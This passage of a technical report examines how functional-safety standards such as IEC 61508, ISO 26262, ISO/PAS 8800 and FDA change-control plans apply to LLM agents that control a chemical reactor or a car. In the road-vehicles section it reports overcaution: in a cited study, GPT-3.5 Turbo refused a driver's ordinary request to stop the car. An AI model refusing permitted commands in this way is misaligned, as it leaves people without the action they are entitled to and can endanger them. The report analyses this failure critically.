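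Ladkin has been the main critic. In *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems* (2022), he doubted that many of the drafters understood machine learning. In a 2024 paper, he argues that TR 5469's basic picture of AI does not fit controllers. He reads it as describing a "model" that stores knowledge and an "algorithm" that queries the model to produce something like a prediction. His counterexample is a NASA F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls, partly so that the pilot could keep flying after losing some control surfaces. The network issued commands that changed what the sensors measured next. He also objected that TR 5469 did not define "model" or "algorithm".

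Part of this criticism no longer applies, because the published text differs from the passages Ladkin quotes. It defines "AI model" and describes it as computing results from trained parameters and inputs, which a controller also does. But his point about feedback still stands, because the published diagram of the three stages omits feedback loops. When the reactor agent opens the valve, the temperature rises, and the new temperature becomes the agent's next input. A developer who checked each stage once could miss an error that grows with every pass through the loop.

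Ladkin proposes judging a model by whether its domain is precise, its answers are accurate and it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. He excludes language models from the paper, but these criteria suit the agent well. For example, "Is the pressure above 8 bar?" is a precise question, while "Did the operator mean stop?" is vague. The agent can write an explanation of its answer, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the agent reached that answer.

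The classes are also partly circular, which is a more basic weakness. An assessor wants to know whether any available methods could make the agent safe enough, but putting the agent in class II already assumes that they can. The class determines which documents apply, and the parties still have to argue about the evidence.

### Which class is the reactor agent?

Suppose the agent replaces the trip, which puts it at level A1 with a SIL 2 target. The case for class II starts with a narrow decision, to shut the valve or leave it open, for which testers know the right answer. The owner can freeze the model, make its output reproducible and keep a complete log. A detector can pass unfamiliar inputs to a simple backup. TR 5469 also accepts statistical evidence as part of the justification, and running 1,500 simulated emergencies is practical.

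The case for class III comes from four questions that developers should ask about their test data:

1. Do the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis? A careful team could manage this.
2. Do they cover all reasonable variations of each scenario? This is possible for pressures and flows, but nobody can list all the ways an operator might describe a problem.
3. Are they large and diverse enough to cover the states the system can be in after training? The agent's context can hold almost any text, so no practical test set could do this.
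4. Do results stay the same under variations that a person would consider equivalent? The rewording tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that they do not always.

Earlier in the process, developers are supposed to design the training data around the identified risks, but the supplier of a general-purpose model finished most of its training before anyone analysed this reactor. Further training to fix one risk can also weaken the protection against another, because the two are not separate within the model. For example, training on "hold the feed" might make the agent worse at handling a cooling failure. An agent that saves notes from batch to batch also comes close to learning in operation, which TR 5469 allows only at level D.

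For the agent as described, the argument for class III is stronger. The argument for class II becomes convincing only if the owner removes the operators' messages, the notes and most of the other text. The agent would then be deciding from a few sensor readings, which ordinary code does better.

If an assessor nevertheless accepted class II, the developer would have to meet IEC 61508 for the surrounding software and TS 22440 for the model. A certificate could then cover the agent in a SIL 2 function, presumably for one model version, prompt and set of tools. In class III the developer has no such route, so the owner would install a conventional trip and move the agent to level C. The trip and the agent's processor could each have a certificate.

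A supplier therefore has a strong incentive to argue for class II, and two certification bodies could put the same agent in different classes.

### A small model with a fixed set of outputs

Suppose the trip uses a small neural network that reads six sensors and can only output "shut" or "leave open". The fixed outputs prevent malformed commands and make testing easier, but the network can still output the wrong one. The limited inputs help much more. If engineers divide each sensor's range into ten bands, there are a million combinations, and testing one point in each takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond per test. For a network this small, a solver may also be able to prove that no reading between those points produces a forbidden output. By contrast, a 20-word message from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁸⁰ possible versions.

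There is a good case for class I here, because TR 5469 allows that classification for a trained model if developers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. A decision tree with a dozen branches would qualify easily, since an engineer can read it like any other program. The neural network might qualify if the solver's proof covered every safety requirement.

The engineers still need to know the right answer for each combination. If a simple rule provides it, the rule can run the trip without the network. The network is useful when the right answer comes from a slow simulation of the chemistry. At one minute per run, a million runs would take about a week on 100 computers. A minute is too long for the trip, so the network would quickly approximate results that engineers had already calculated and checked.

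If the proof left gaps, the network would be class II. The developer would need complementary evidence for the gaps, such as statistical tests and a monitor for unusual readings, and would have to wait for TS 22440. For a class I network, the draft of edition 3 applies without that wait, so the developer could use the ordinary software requirements.

A small language model that turns an operator's message into one of four commands is a harder case. It has fewer possible outputs than the agent, but its inputs are just as unrestricted, so the second and fourth questions about test data remain unanswered. If it were part of the trip function, it would probably still be class III. The owner could restrict operators to a list of approved phrases, but a lookup table could then replace the model.

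## Models bought from a supplier and changed after approval

A certificate for the reactor agent would name one version of its model, and the plant's owner may have no control over that version. Most companies that build agents use a model that another company trained. They either call a hosted model on the supplier's servers or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it themselves. Functional safety standards already have rules for accepting software that someone else wrote and for changing software after approval. Both sets of rules are hard to meet with a hosted model, but a company can at least keep a downloaded model unchanged.

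### IEC 61508's three routes

Part 3 offers three routes for using existing software in a safety function. Route 1, compliant development, is for software whose original developer followed the standard from the start. Route 2, proven in use, is for software with a good enough operating record. Route 3 is a later assessment of software whose developer did not follow the standard.

All three routes require a safety manual. Under CASS (2023), an industry scheme for assessing conformity to IEC 61508, the manual should give the software's exact version and configuration, the hardware it needs, its outstanding faults, its safe state, and the rules its users must obey. Every claim in the manual needs evidence, which can come from the supplier or the company that builds the software into a system. Without any evidence, nobody may use the software in a safety-related system.

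Current language models cannot qualify under Route 1, because their developers did not follow Part 3 and could not have completed several of its steps for the weights. Even if a future model were certified, the assessor would still have to check that the certified version and configuration match those at the plant. The owner of a downloaded model can do this by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, but the user of a hosted model cannot, because they see only a version name.

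IEC published a technical specification for Route 2 in 2016, covering SIL 1 and SIL 2. A claim must document every combination of input data, execution order and timing that the new use will involve. Each combination must have occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware and with an identical pattern of demands. IEC notes that this could be difficult to show for analogue data or a clock signal. The reactor agent reads analogue pressure and temperature signals, and it is even harder to show for free text from operators. In the third edition, IEC moves these rules into Part 3 and extends them to the two highest grades of systematic capability, a measure of how well a developer guarded against systematic failures.

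The assessor would also ask for a release history, an auditable count of copies in use, a calculation of operating hours and a record of faults. A hosting company could produce most of this from its logs, but it seldom learns which answers were wrong. For a downloaded model, nobody knows how many copies are running. The owner could log what the frozen agent would do at the plant, but real emergencies are too rare for the log to include enough of them.

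Route 3 looks the most promising because it does not depend on how the developer worked, but it calls for a precise design specification, which does not exist for the weights of either kind of model. The owner first writes requirements as precise as those for new safety software, which is possible for a pressure trip. The assessor then looks for the design specification and for documented reviews and tests of all parts of the code.

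Route 3 also requires proof that functions the plant doesn't need cannot interfere with safety. CASS accepts removing them, disabling them, separating them or testing extensively for interference. Nobody can cleanly remove an unneeded ability, such as translating French, from a model. A few lines of code can discard every output except "shut" and "leave open", but the model could still choose the wrong one.

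| Document | Who holds it for a hosted model | Who holds it for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for this job | Owner | Owner |
| Exact weights and configuration | Supplier | Owner |
| Training records | Supplier | Original developer |
| Design specification of the weights | Nobody | Nobody |
| Serving software and hardware records | Supplier | Owner |
| Operating hours | Supplier | Nobody |
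| Complete fault history | Nobody | Nobody |
| Safety manual | Nobody yet; only the supplier could complete it | Nobody yet; an engineering company could write much of it |
| Results of tests on the reactor | Owner | Owner |

Neither model gets through any of the routes for a SIL 2 trip.

### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262 has separate procedures for qualifying a software component and for arguing that one is proven in use. Both remain topics in the working draft of Part 8 of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles*, whose comment period closed in March 2026. To qualify a component, a car maker specifies what it must do, tests it in normal conditions and after faults, and lists its known errors. The result applies only to the version tested. A downloaded model could meet that condition, but the specification requirement would be hard to meet for any model, downloaded or not, for the same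 reason as under Route 3.

IEC 62304 is more accommodating. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for an existing software component that nobody developed for use in a medical device, or that lacks adequate development records. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, list the manufacturer's duties:

- plan the component's integration, testing and risk management
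- specify its functions, performance and hardware
- check the faults its maintainer publishes for effects on safety
- assess the risks of every change to it
- keep a register of all such components

They argue that a third-party model counts as SOUP whether the device includes it as a library, calls it as a service or loads it as data. They also want the model's developer to document the input data, the design of the algorithm and its output decisions.

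A manufacturer could do most of this for either kind of model. The duty to check published faults is the hardest to meet, because model developers publish test results but rarely a numbered list of bugs. The manufacturer also cannot treat the whole agent as SOUP. According to the Johner Institute, a 2015 note to the definition excludes complete medical device software systems.

Auditors disagree about hosted models. OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), an article by a consultant to device makers, collects informal, anonymous opinions from auditors of devices for the European market. Some compare a hosted model to any other software library, which might also go offline or lose its maintainer, and recommend heavy logging and monitoring. Others reject hosted models because the manufacturer must control the whole development lifecycle. They worry that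 the supplier might change the weights, shorten answers when its servers are busy or end the contract. The consultant strongly favours the first view. He points out that customers can request a dated version of a model, and that a small company's own servers may be less reliable than the supplier's. These points are reasonable for a device that can wait or fail safely, but weaker for a trip, where the owner has to prove that the version stayed the same.

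### What counts as a modification

Under IEC 61508, the owner must keep every item that affects the software under configuration management. According to CASS, these items include existing components, test plans and development tools. The owner must be able to prevent unauthorised changes, rebuild any earlier version and keep master copies for as long as the software is in operation. The user of a hosted model cannot do any of these things for the model's weights.

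Each change starts with a request that states the reason, the scope and the hazards it might affect. An impact analysis then identifies the affected parts and documents, and the lifecycle phase the developers must return to. After someone authorises the change, engineers verify the changed and affected modules and revalidate the complete system. They also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. The third edition of the IEC standard adds requirements on regression testing.

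None of this was written with prompts or agent memories in mind. Applied to the reactor, the rules would probably have these results.

| Change | The agent is the trip | The agent runs the batch behind a conventional trip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reopens the certificate; repeat all validation | Trip's certificate stands; estimate the overfeed rate again |
| Prompt | Reopens the certificate; repeat all validation | Estimate the overfeed rate again |
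| Tools | Reopens the certificate, starting with the hazard analysis | Return to the hazard analysis |
| Retrieved documents | Reopens it if the text can affect a valve command | Review the text and test the affected tasks |
| Memory | Every saved note could reopen it, so clear the notes | Clear the notes or test with realistic ones |
| Hosting hardware | Compare the model's scores bit by bit; repeat validation if any differ | Run regression tests |

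In the right-hand column, the certificate covers only the trip, so the agent can change without recertification. The owner still has to check that the trip's SIL is high enough.

Retrieved documents are passages that the agent finds in the plant's files and adds to its context. They resemble configuration data, such as a table of alarm limits, but engineers can give an alarm limit a permitted range and reject values outside it, which they can't do with the text of a procedure. If someone adds "operators may hold the feed during sampling" to a procedure, that sentence could change a valve command as easily as an edit to the prompt could.

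An agent's memory is the hardest part to fit into change control. IEC 61508 requires someone to authorise every software modification, but nobody authorises the notes an agent writes to itself. The owner could argue that the notes are input data, not software, but then the tests would have to cover any note the agent might write.

### Why impact analysis fails for retrained weights

Suppose engineers lower the pressure limit in a conventional trip from 8 to 7.5 bar. The program has 40 modules, three of which read the limit. They review and test those three, then validate the whole system. The reviews and module tests for the other 37 remain valid because those modules neither use the limit nor depend on anything that does. This is one reason Part 3 recommends modular software whose modules hide their internal data from each other.

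A model's weights have no such boundaries, so further training on "hold the feed" can also change how the model responds to a cooling failure. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The change then fits in a small file, but the model still uses the extra weights for every token, so the change can affect any response.

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases that the old model handled correctly. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 orders, the old model gets 200 wrong and the retrained one gets 100 wrong. If the old model handled 60 of those 100 correctly, the update has fixed 160 errors and introduced 60. Operators may have relied on the old behaviour in those 60 cases.

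Changes to conventional software can also have distant effects, for example through shared memory or timing, so engineers validate the complete system again. An owner can do the same for a model, and rerunning the reactor's 1,500 simulated emergencies takes only 250 hours. However, retraining leaves the assessor with no sound basis for deciding which older test results still apply, whereas most of them carry over after a change to the code.

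### Approving changes in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes before making them. Congress gave this a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for devices that use AI, and FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

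1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will put them into effect.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of the changes' effects on each other, and of all of them together.

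The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The manufacturer must not release an update that fails its criteria if it cannot resolve the failure.

Two of the FDA's recommendations would be useful for any model. The first is to compare each update with the original device as well as with the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, ten updates that were each allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy could lose ten points in total. The second is to keep test data away from the developers and to guard against them learning too much from repeated use of the same test set. On the reactor, engineers who reword the prompt after seeing which emergencies the agent failed to handle would need new emergencies for the next test.

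The planned changes must be few, specific and testable, and they must stay within the device's intended use. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer has approval to retrain it for a particular group of patients, but cannot evaluate the results by the method named in the protocol and uses another. It then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change. In another example, retraining enables a patient monitor to predict a crisis before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan covered only a reduction in false alarms. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission.

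Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study in which only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Regulators are still extending the idea. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, and an international forum of regulators has issued its own guidance for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI and published a discussion paper on it in August (FDA, 2026).

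European auditors sometimes allow something similar without a formal plan. In OpenRegulatory's experience, manufacturers can often release new weights without involving the auditor's organisation if performance on a test set has improved and they have made no riskier changes. This does not apply when they switch to a different model.

CASS's checklist for IEC 61508 has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, and calls for a request, an impact analysis and an authorisation for each change. An owner and a certification body could agree on a protocol and its acceptance criteria in advance, which would reduce disputes later. But the FDA's plan suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A reactor owner cannot describe the data or training methods of a model that its supplier has not built yet, so replacing a model with its successor would be hard to approve in advance.

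### Six months' notice

Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the reactor agent's hosted model in six months. OpenRegulatory gives the example that a model might become unavailable in two years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 20 years would replace its model about nine times.

If the agent runs the batch behind a conventional trip, the trip's certificate stands. The hazard analysis assumed 0.5 dangerous overfeeds a year, and the owner has to check that the new model is no worse. By the rule of three, this takes

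3 / 0.5 = 6 years

of operation without a dangerous overfeed. Three months with the new agent's commands going only to a log would support a limit of just 12 a year. Simulation is faster. If a batch takes a day, six years is about 2,200 batches, and 20 simulators running at ten times real speed would finish them in 11 days. The result depends on how closely the simulated batches resemble real ones.

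The owner could avoid most of this by buying a better trip at the start. At 12 overfeeds a year, the trip works in high demand mode. Its hardware has to meet the same limit, at the strict end of SIL 2, as the interlock that received 50 dangerous commands a year. The trip's logic could miss at most one overfeed in 12,000, which is realistic for a simple pressure limit if the sensor can detect every dangerous overfeed in time. The owner could then change models without proving that each new one errs only once in two years.

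Now suppose that an assessor had certified the agent as the trip itself. The certificate names the old model, so it does not cover the successor. A tight but possible schedule would be:

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record the modification request, choose a replacement and revisit the hazard analysis |
| 2–3 | Adapt the prompt and tool formats, using practice emergencies |
| 4 | Run 1,500 new emergencies |
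| 5 | Assessor reviews the evidence; the new agent runs at the plant with its commands going only to a log |
| 6 | Switch during a planned shutdown |

The schedule has little room for failure. Even an agent ten times better than the target has about a one in four chance of failing at least one of the 1,500 emergencies. Engineers would then have to correct it and start again with new ones. Allowing several attempts also weakens the evidence. An agent exactly at the limit passes one attempt 5% of the time, but it passes at least one of three attempts

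1 − 0.95³ = 14%

of the time, assuming the corrections make it no better. To bring this back to 5%, each attempt would need about 2,040 emergencies, or 340 hours of simulation.

If no replacement passes by the deadline, the reactor has no trip and must stop. The owner cannot go back to the old model, because the supplier has switched it off. If the model were in the guarded role instead, operators could run the batches by hand or use a conventional controller until a new model was ready.

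An owner who downloads a model can keep using it after its developer retires it, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy. The owner would still need spare processors of the same type, because a newer type might change the model's results. An owner who prefers a hosted model could ask for a contract that requires the supplier to provide a copy of the weights and serving software when it retires the model. Without such a clause, the certificate stops being useful when the supplier retires the model.

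## Road vehicles

Three documents cover AI safety in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but does not perform well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both for AI. A language model's mistakes mostly fall under ISO 21448, which lacks the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) and graded tables of software methods found in ISO 26262. A carmaker therefore has more freedom in how to argue that a model is safe, but fewer fixed criteria to base the argument on.

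### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 applies when a car's electronics depart from their design, for example because a wire breaks or a programmer makes a coding error. The third edition will keep this limit, judging by the working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*. The draft's scope excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong. For example, a camera system may be unable to tell a white lorry from a bright sky even though it has no malfunction.

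ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance, and for the triggering conditions that turn them into hazards. They make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then test widely to find unknown ones.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a language model. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses a model to turn a driver's speech into vehicle commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The hardware was intact and the surrounding program ran as written, but the model was not good enough at the job. The triggering condition was an ordinary request.

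Under IEC 61508, the refusal to stop would be a systematic failure, like the reactor agent's misreading of "hold the feed". The car standards instead separate malfunctions from insufficiencies, though not very sharply. If the carmaker's specification says that the car must stop on request, the refusal could count as a malfunction. This distinction matters less under PAS 8800, which covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements.

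| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes a weight, and the car ignores "stop" | ISO 26262, adapted by PAS 8800 |
| Ordinary code sends "stop" to the wrong script | ISO 26262 |
| The model refuses "Stop here please" | ISO 21448, adapted by PAS 8800 |
| An AI engine controller performs poorly on cold days | PAS 8800 alone |

The last row follows an example in ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on situational awareness from sensors and algorithms, so it does not apply to engine tuning.

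### From a hazard to an AI safety requirement

Carmakers do the hazard analysis before applying PAS 8800. If they find that a car with spoken controls must stop when someone asks it to, they then have to turn that finding into requirements for the model.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a summary from February 2026, lists the inputs for this step: the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI, the definition of the input space, the desired safety properties and the results of safety analyses. The inputs also include insufficiencies found during operation, so the carmaker may have to return to this step after the car is on sale.

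The input space is the range of inputs the AI has to handle. For spoken controls, it includes languages, accents, road noise and several people talking at once. Engineers can list most of these conditions, but not every sentence that means "stop".

PAS 8800 has a separate lifecycle for datasets, which starts with a safety analysis and continues through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For example, the safety analysis might show that the voice recordings contain hardly any frightened speech. The carmaker could then require a set number of recordings with frightened speech, collect them, and check that the labels are right and that the voices resemble those of real passengers.

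Engineers test the AI component alone and then as part of the larger system. They must decide which tests can be virtual and which need a real car. They analyse the causes of the errors they find, and the results may lead them to change the data, the model or the architecture and repeat the tests.

### The role of quantitative targets

ISO/PAS 8800 discusses metrics and thresholds, but ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk. Each carmaker therefore has to build its own assurance argument from quantitative evidence and qualitative reasoning.

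A number for the model has to come from a target for the whole car. Suppose the carmaker accepts one dangerous missed stop in ten million hours of driving. Passengers ask the car to stop once in 100 hours, and if the model fails, the driver brakes in time in 99 cases out of 100. (All of these figures are invented.) If x is the share of requests the model gets wrong, then

0.01 × x × 0.01 ≤ 0.0000001, so x ≤ 0.001.

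By the rule of three, engineers need 3,000 independent requests without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. If nobody is ready to brake, the probability that nobody brakes in time rises from 0.01 to 1. The model's failure rate must then be at most one in 100,000, and the test needs 300,000 requests without a failure.

This division is easy for a single spoken command but much harder for driving as a whole. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the car's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI. It argues that the existing standards do not achieve this conversion for level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Even the right unit for an error rate is open to dispute, because missing a pedestrian in one frame of video may be harmless, but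 missing them in the next twenty may be fatal.

### After the car is on the road

Under PAS 8800, the carmaker should plan field monitoring, collect data, evaluate new risks and periodically review the assurance argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes continuous learning from real-world data in the lifecycle. This should not mean that the model's weights change while someone is driving. PAS 8800's section on retraining also covers revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model.

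A document on AI from the UN's vehicle regulators also treats every retrained model as a new version, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The carmaker must verify, validate and assess the new version, then deliver it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. It is less clear how this applies to a language model that saves notes about its driver, because saving notes doesn't retrain the model. Feakins and colleagues switched off Talk2Drive's memory for their tests, so their results don't cover this case.

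### Does PAS 8800 fit a pretrained language model?

The scope does not exclude language models. ISO covers machine learning in general, without the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it gives carmakers little guidance specific to prompts, tool calls or token sampling.

PAS 8800 also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it offers little help to a carmaker whose engineers use a language model to write brake software. It excludes the development of AI elements that are outside the vehicle, though it covers their interactions with the car. If a carmaker installs a downloaded model in the car, the model's development is in scope, but if the car calls a hosted model, only the interaction is. ISO suggests using PAS 8800 as a reference for outside elements that have no guidance of their own, and moving the model to a supplier's server should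 not make the safety argument easier.

The specification suits narrow models better than LLM agents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. A carmaker can control more with a model of this kind, as the comparison below shows.

| Step | Battery-charge model | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Measured quantities with known ranges | Almost any sentence |
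| Training data | The carmaker can collect and check them | The carmaker usually never sees them |
| Test data | Recorded batteries at known charge levels | Recorded requests, with disputed cases |
| Retraining | The carmaker can repeat the whole process | The carmaker can only add training to a finished model |

Feakins and colleagues describe this as a problem of "upstream" and "downstream" assurance. The AI company makes the decisions about data and training upstream, while the carmaker has to show downstream that the model is safe in a particular car. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the carmaker's own data, gives the carmaker back some control. But Feakins and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects, so good records for the new data would not show that the finished model was safe.

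They also examine what PAS 8800 offers on value alignment, which roughly means that an AI behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose. It covers the subject in a few short sections and suggests five methods:

- Adversarial testing and robustness testing are open to any carmaker.
- An ethical framework can help decide what the model should do, but does not show that it will.
- Value specification, for a language model, mostly means writing instructions in the prompt. Feakins and colleagues cite a comparison of this to a fox guarding the henhouse.
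- Reward modelling trains a model on judgements of its answers. It is expensive, and usually the AI company does it.

"Alignment" is an awkward heading for failures such as an LLM agent refusing to stop a car. AI companies train models to refuse some requests because refusing is often the safer response in a chat, but refusing to stop a car may be the most dangerous response available.

A carmaker could write an assurance argument for a pretrained model that follows the form of PAS 8800, but the part about training data would be nearly empty. The carmaker would have to compensate with tests, which have the same limits as any tests of a language model. It would have a stronger argument if it assigned the safety requirement to a conventional path that works whatever the model does, such as a brake pedal or an emergency stop button. It could then assign the whole ASIL to that path, which is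 the only realistic form of decomposition for such a model.

### What is changing in the ISO standards

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still at an early stage. The comment period on the second working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. In its *Automotive Standards Update*, the consultancy Omnex expects ISO to send a full draft to national committees at the end of 2027 and publish in the second quarter of 2028. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing and certification company UL Solutions had predicted publication in 2027, with Part 6, which covers software, tailored to machine learning. Omnex still lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees have to close. It also does not expect a full draft of the next edition of ISO 21448 until the end of 2028.

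Meanwhile, ISO is preparing guidance on applying PAS 8800. DIN's project notice *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists 2 June 2026 as the start date for work on a technical report, ISO/TR 25016. A companion report, ISO/TR 25026, was started the same day and will cover ways to evaluate AI safety, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Both reports will contain only guidance, but the second could be more useful for a language model if it specifies which metrics count as evidence for which claims.

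ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), also covers automated driving, at levels 3 and 4. A level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain. Carmakers following the specification define the acceptable risk, derive safety requirements, validate the system and monitor it in use. One annex applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. Others give worked examples, including a numerical risk target and validation by calculating collision rates. These examples partly answer the complaint that nobody has broken the car's risk down into targets, but a carmaker may choose a different method. ISO published the specification in April 2025 and had registered a new edition as a project by December, according to ISO.

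### The UN rules on automated driving

ISO standards are voluntary, but a company may sell only cars that meet vehicle regulations. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide written before the vote, explains why there are two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

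Both apply from level 3 upwards. The manufacturer has to use a safety case to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires this kind of structured argument. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, credible test tools, a data recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring after sale.

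According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules are more open to a language model than IEC 61508 is, because they don't require anyone to be able to read the model's weights and the authority judges the driving system as a whole. The manufacturer still has to produce evidence of how the system drives, and a model that drives well on average may fail badly in rare situations. National authorities could also reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

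Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the contracting parties six months from 30 July to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote. The forum has planned at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

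Its work on AI is behind that schedule. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists risks, such as poor traceability and gradual changes in a company's processes, and ways to manage them. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* includes a request for an extension until June 2027 to finish the document. An authority that receives a safety case for a language model early next year will therefore have no finished UN guidance on AI.

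China has its own binding rule, GB 44721:2026, published on the same day as the treaty notice. It applies to new types of level 3 and 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. If the driver of a level 3 car does not take over when needed, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Steering to the roadside requires continued control, so if a language model is driving and fails, a separate controller must be able to finish the manoeuvre.

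| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, third edition | Working drafts; publication expected in 2028 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/TR 25016 and ISO/TR 25026 | Projects begun June 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published April 2025; new edition begun |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period |
| GB 44721:2026 (China) | Published; applies from July 2027 |

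### What language models do in cars

Feakins and colleagues sort the uses into four groups. In support tasks, a model handles speech for navigation or entertainment and has no control over the car's motion. In risk assessment, it helps engineers find hazards before the car is built. In decision assistance, it explains what the driving system is doing. In decision control, its output changes how the car moves.

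The use of language models for support tasks is well established, and companies have begun public-road trials of models that explain driving decisions. One example is LINGO-2, a vision-language-action model that the British company Wayve announced in 2024. It takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions and words. Carmakers reportedly also intend to put language models into automated control systems. But the public research on control is mostly exploratory and leaves out the assurance details that the standards require.

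Talk2Drive belongs to the fourth group. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the driver's words, and a language model picks a script that operates the car. Feakins and colleagues tested it with four models. For each model, they spoke 30 commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They compared the chosen scripts with those from simple keyword rules.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 100 km/h | Agreement with keyword rules |
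|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 2.9 km | 19 of 30 |

The last column doesn't measure correctness. For "Please speed up" on the motorway, the keyword rules chose a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. The individual errors are more informative. In the Claude run, Whisper returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a change to the left lane. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper turned an English sentence about leaving an event into Welsh, and the model still picked an action, which happened to match the rules. A line of code could reject an empty text, and a language check would probably have caught the Welsh.

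Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. This is too broad, because they tested only one such model in one configuration. A carmaker could limit the delay as on the reactor, with dedicated hardware, a token limit and fallback code. Their more cautious conclusion, that such failures can occur even in good test conditions, is sound. Thirty commands per model are too few to show how often they occur, and even a perfect score would have supported only a failure rate below about 10%. All four models are also about a year old or older. The refusal came from the oldest, and the other three chose to stop.

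They then wrote a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, and found it incomplete for both alignment and delay. Among other gaps, it was unclear how a monitor would detect that the model had misjudged a request.

### Certificates for companies and certificates for products

According to ISO's draft, some requirements of ISO 26262 concern the product, while others concern the development process and help to show what an organisation is capable of. A company can therefore hold a certificate for its process without having a certified product. A buyer who sees a driving model advertised as "ISO 26262 certified" should ask whether the certificate covers the product or the process.

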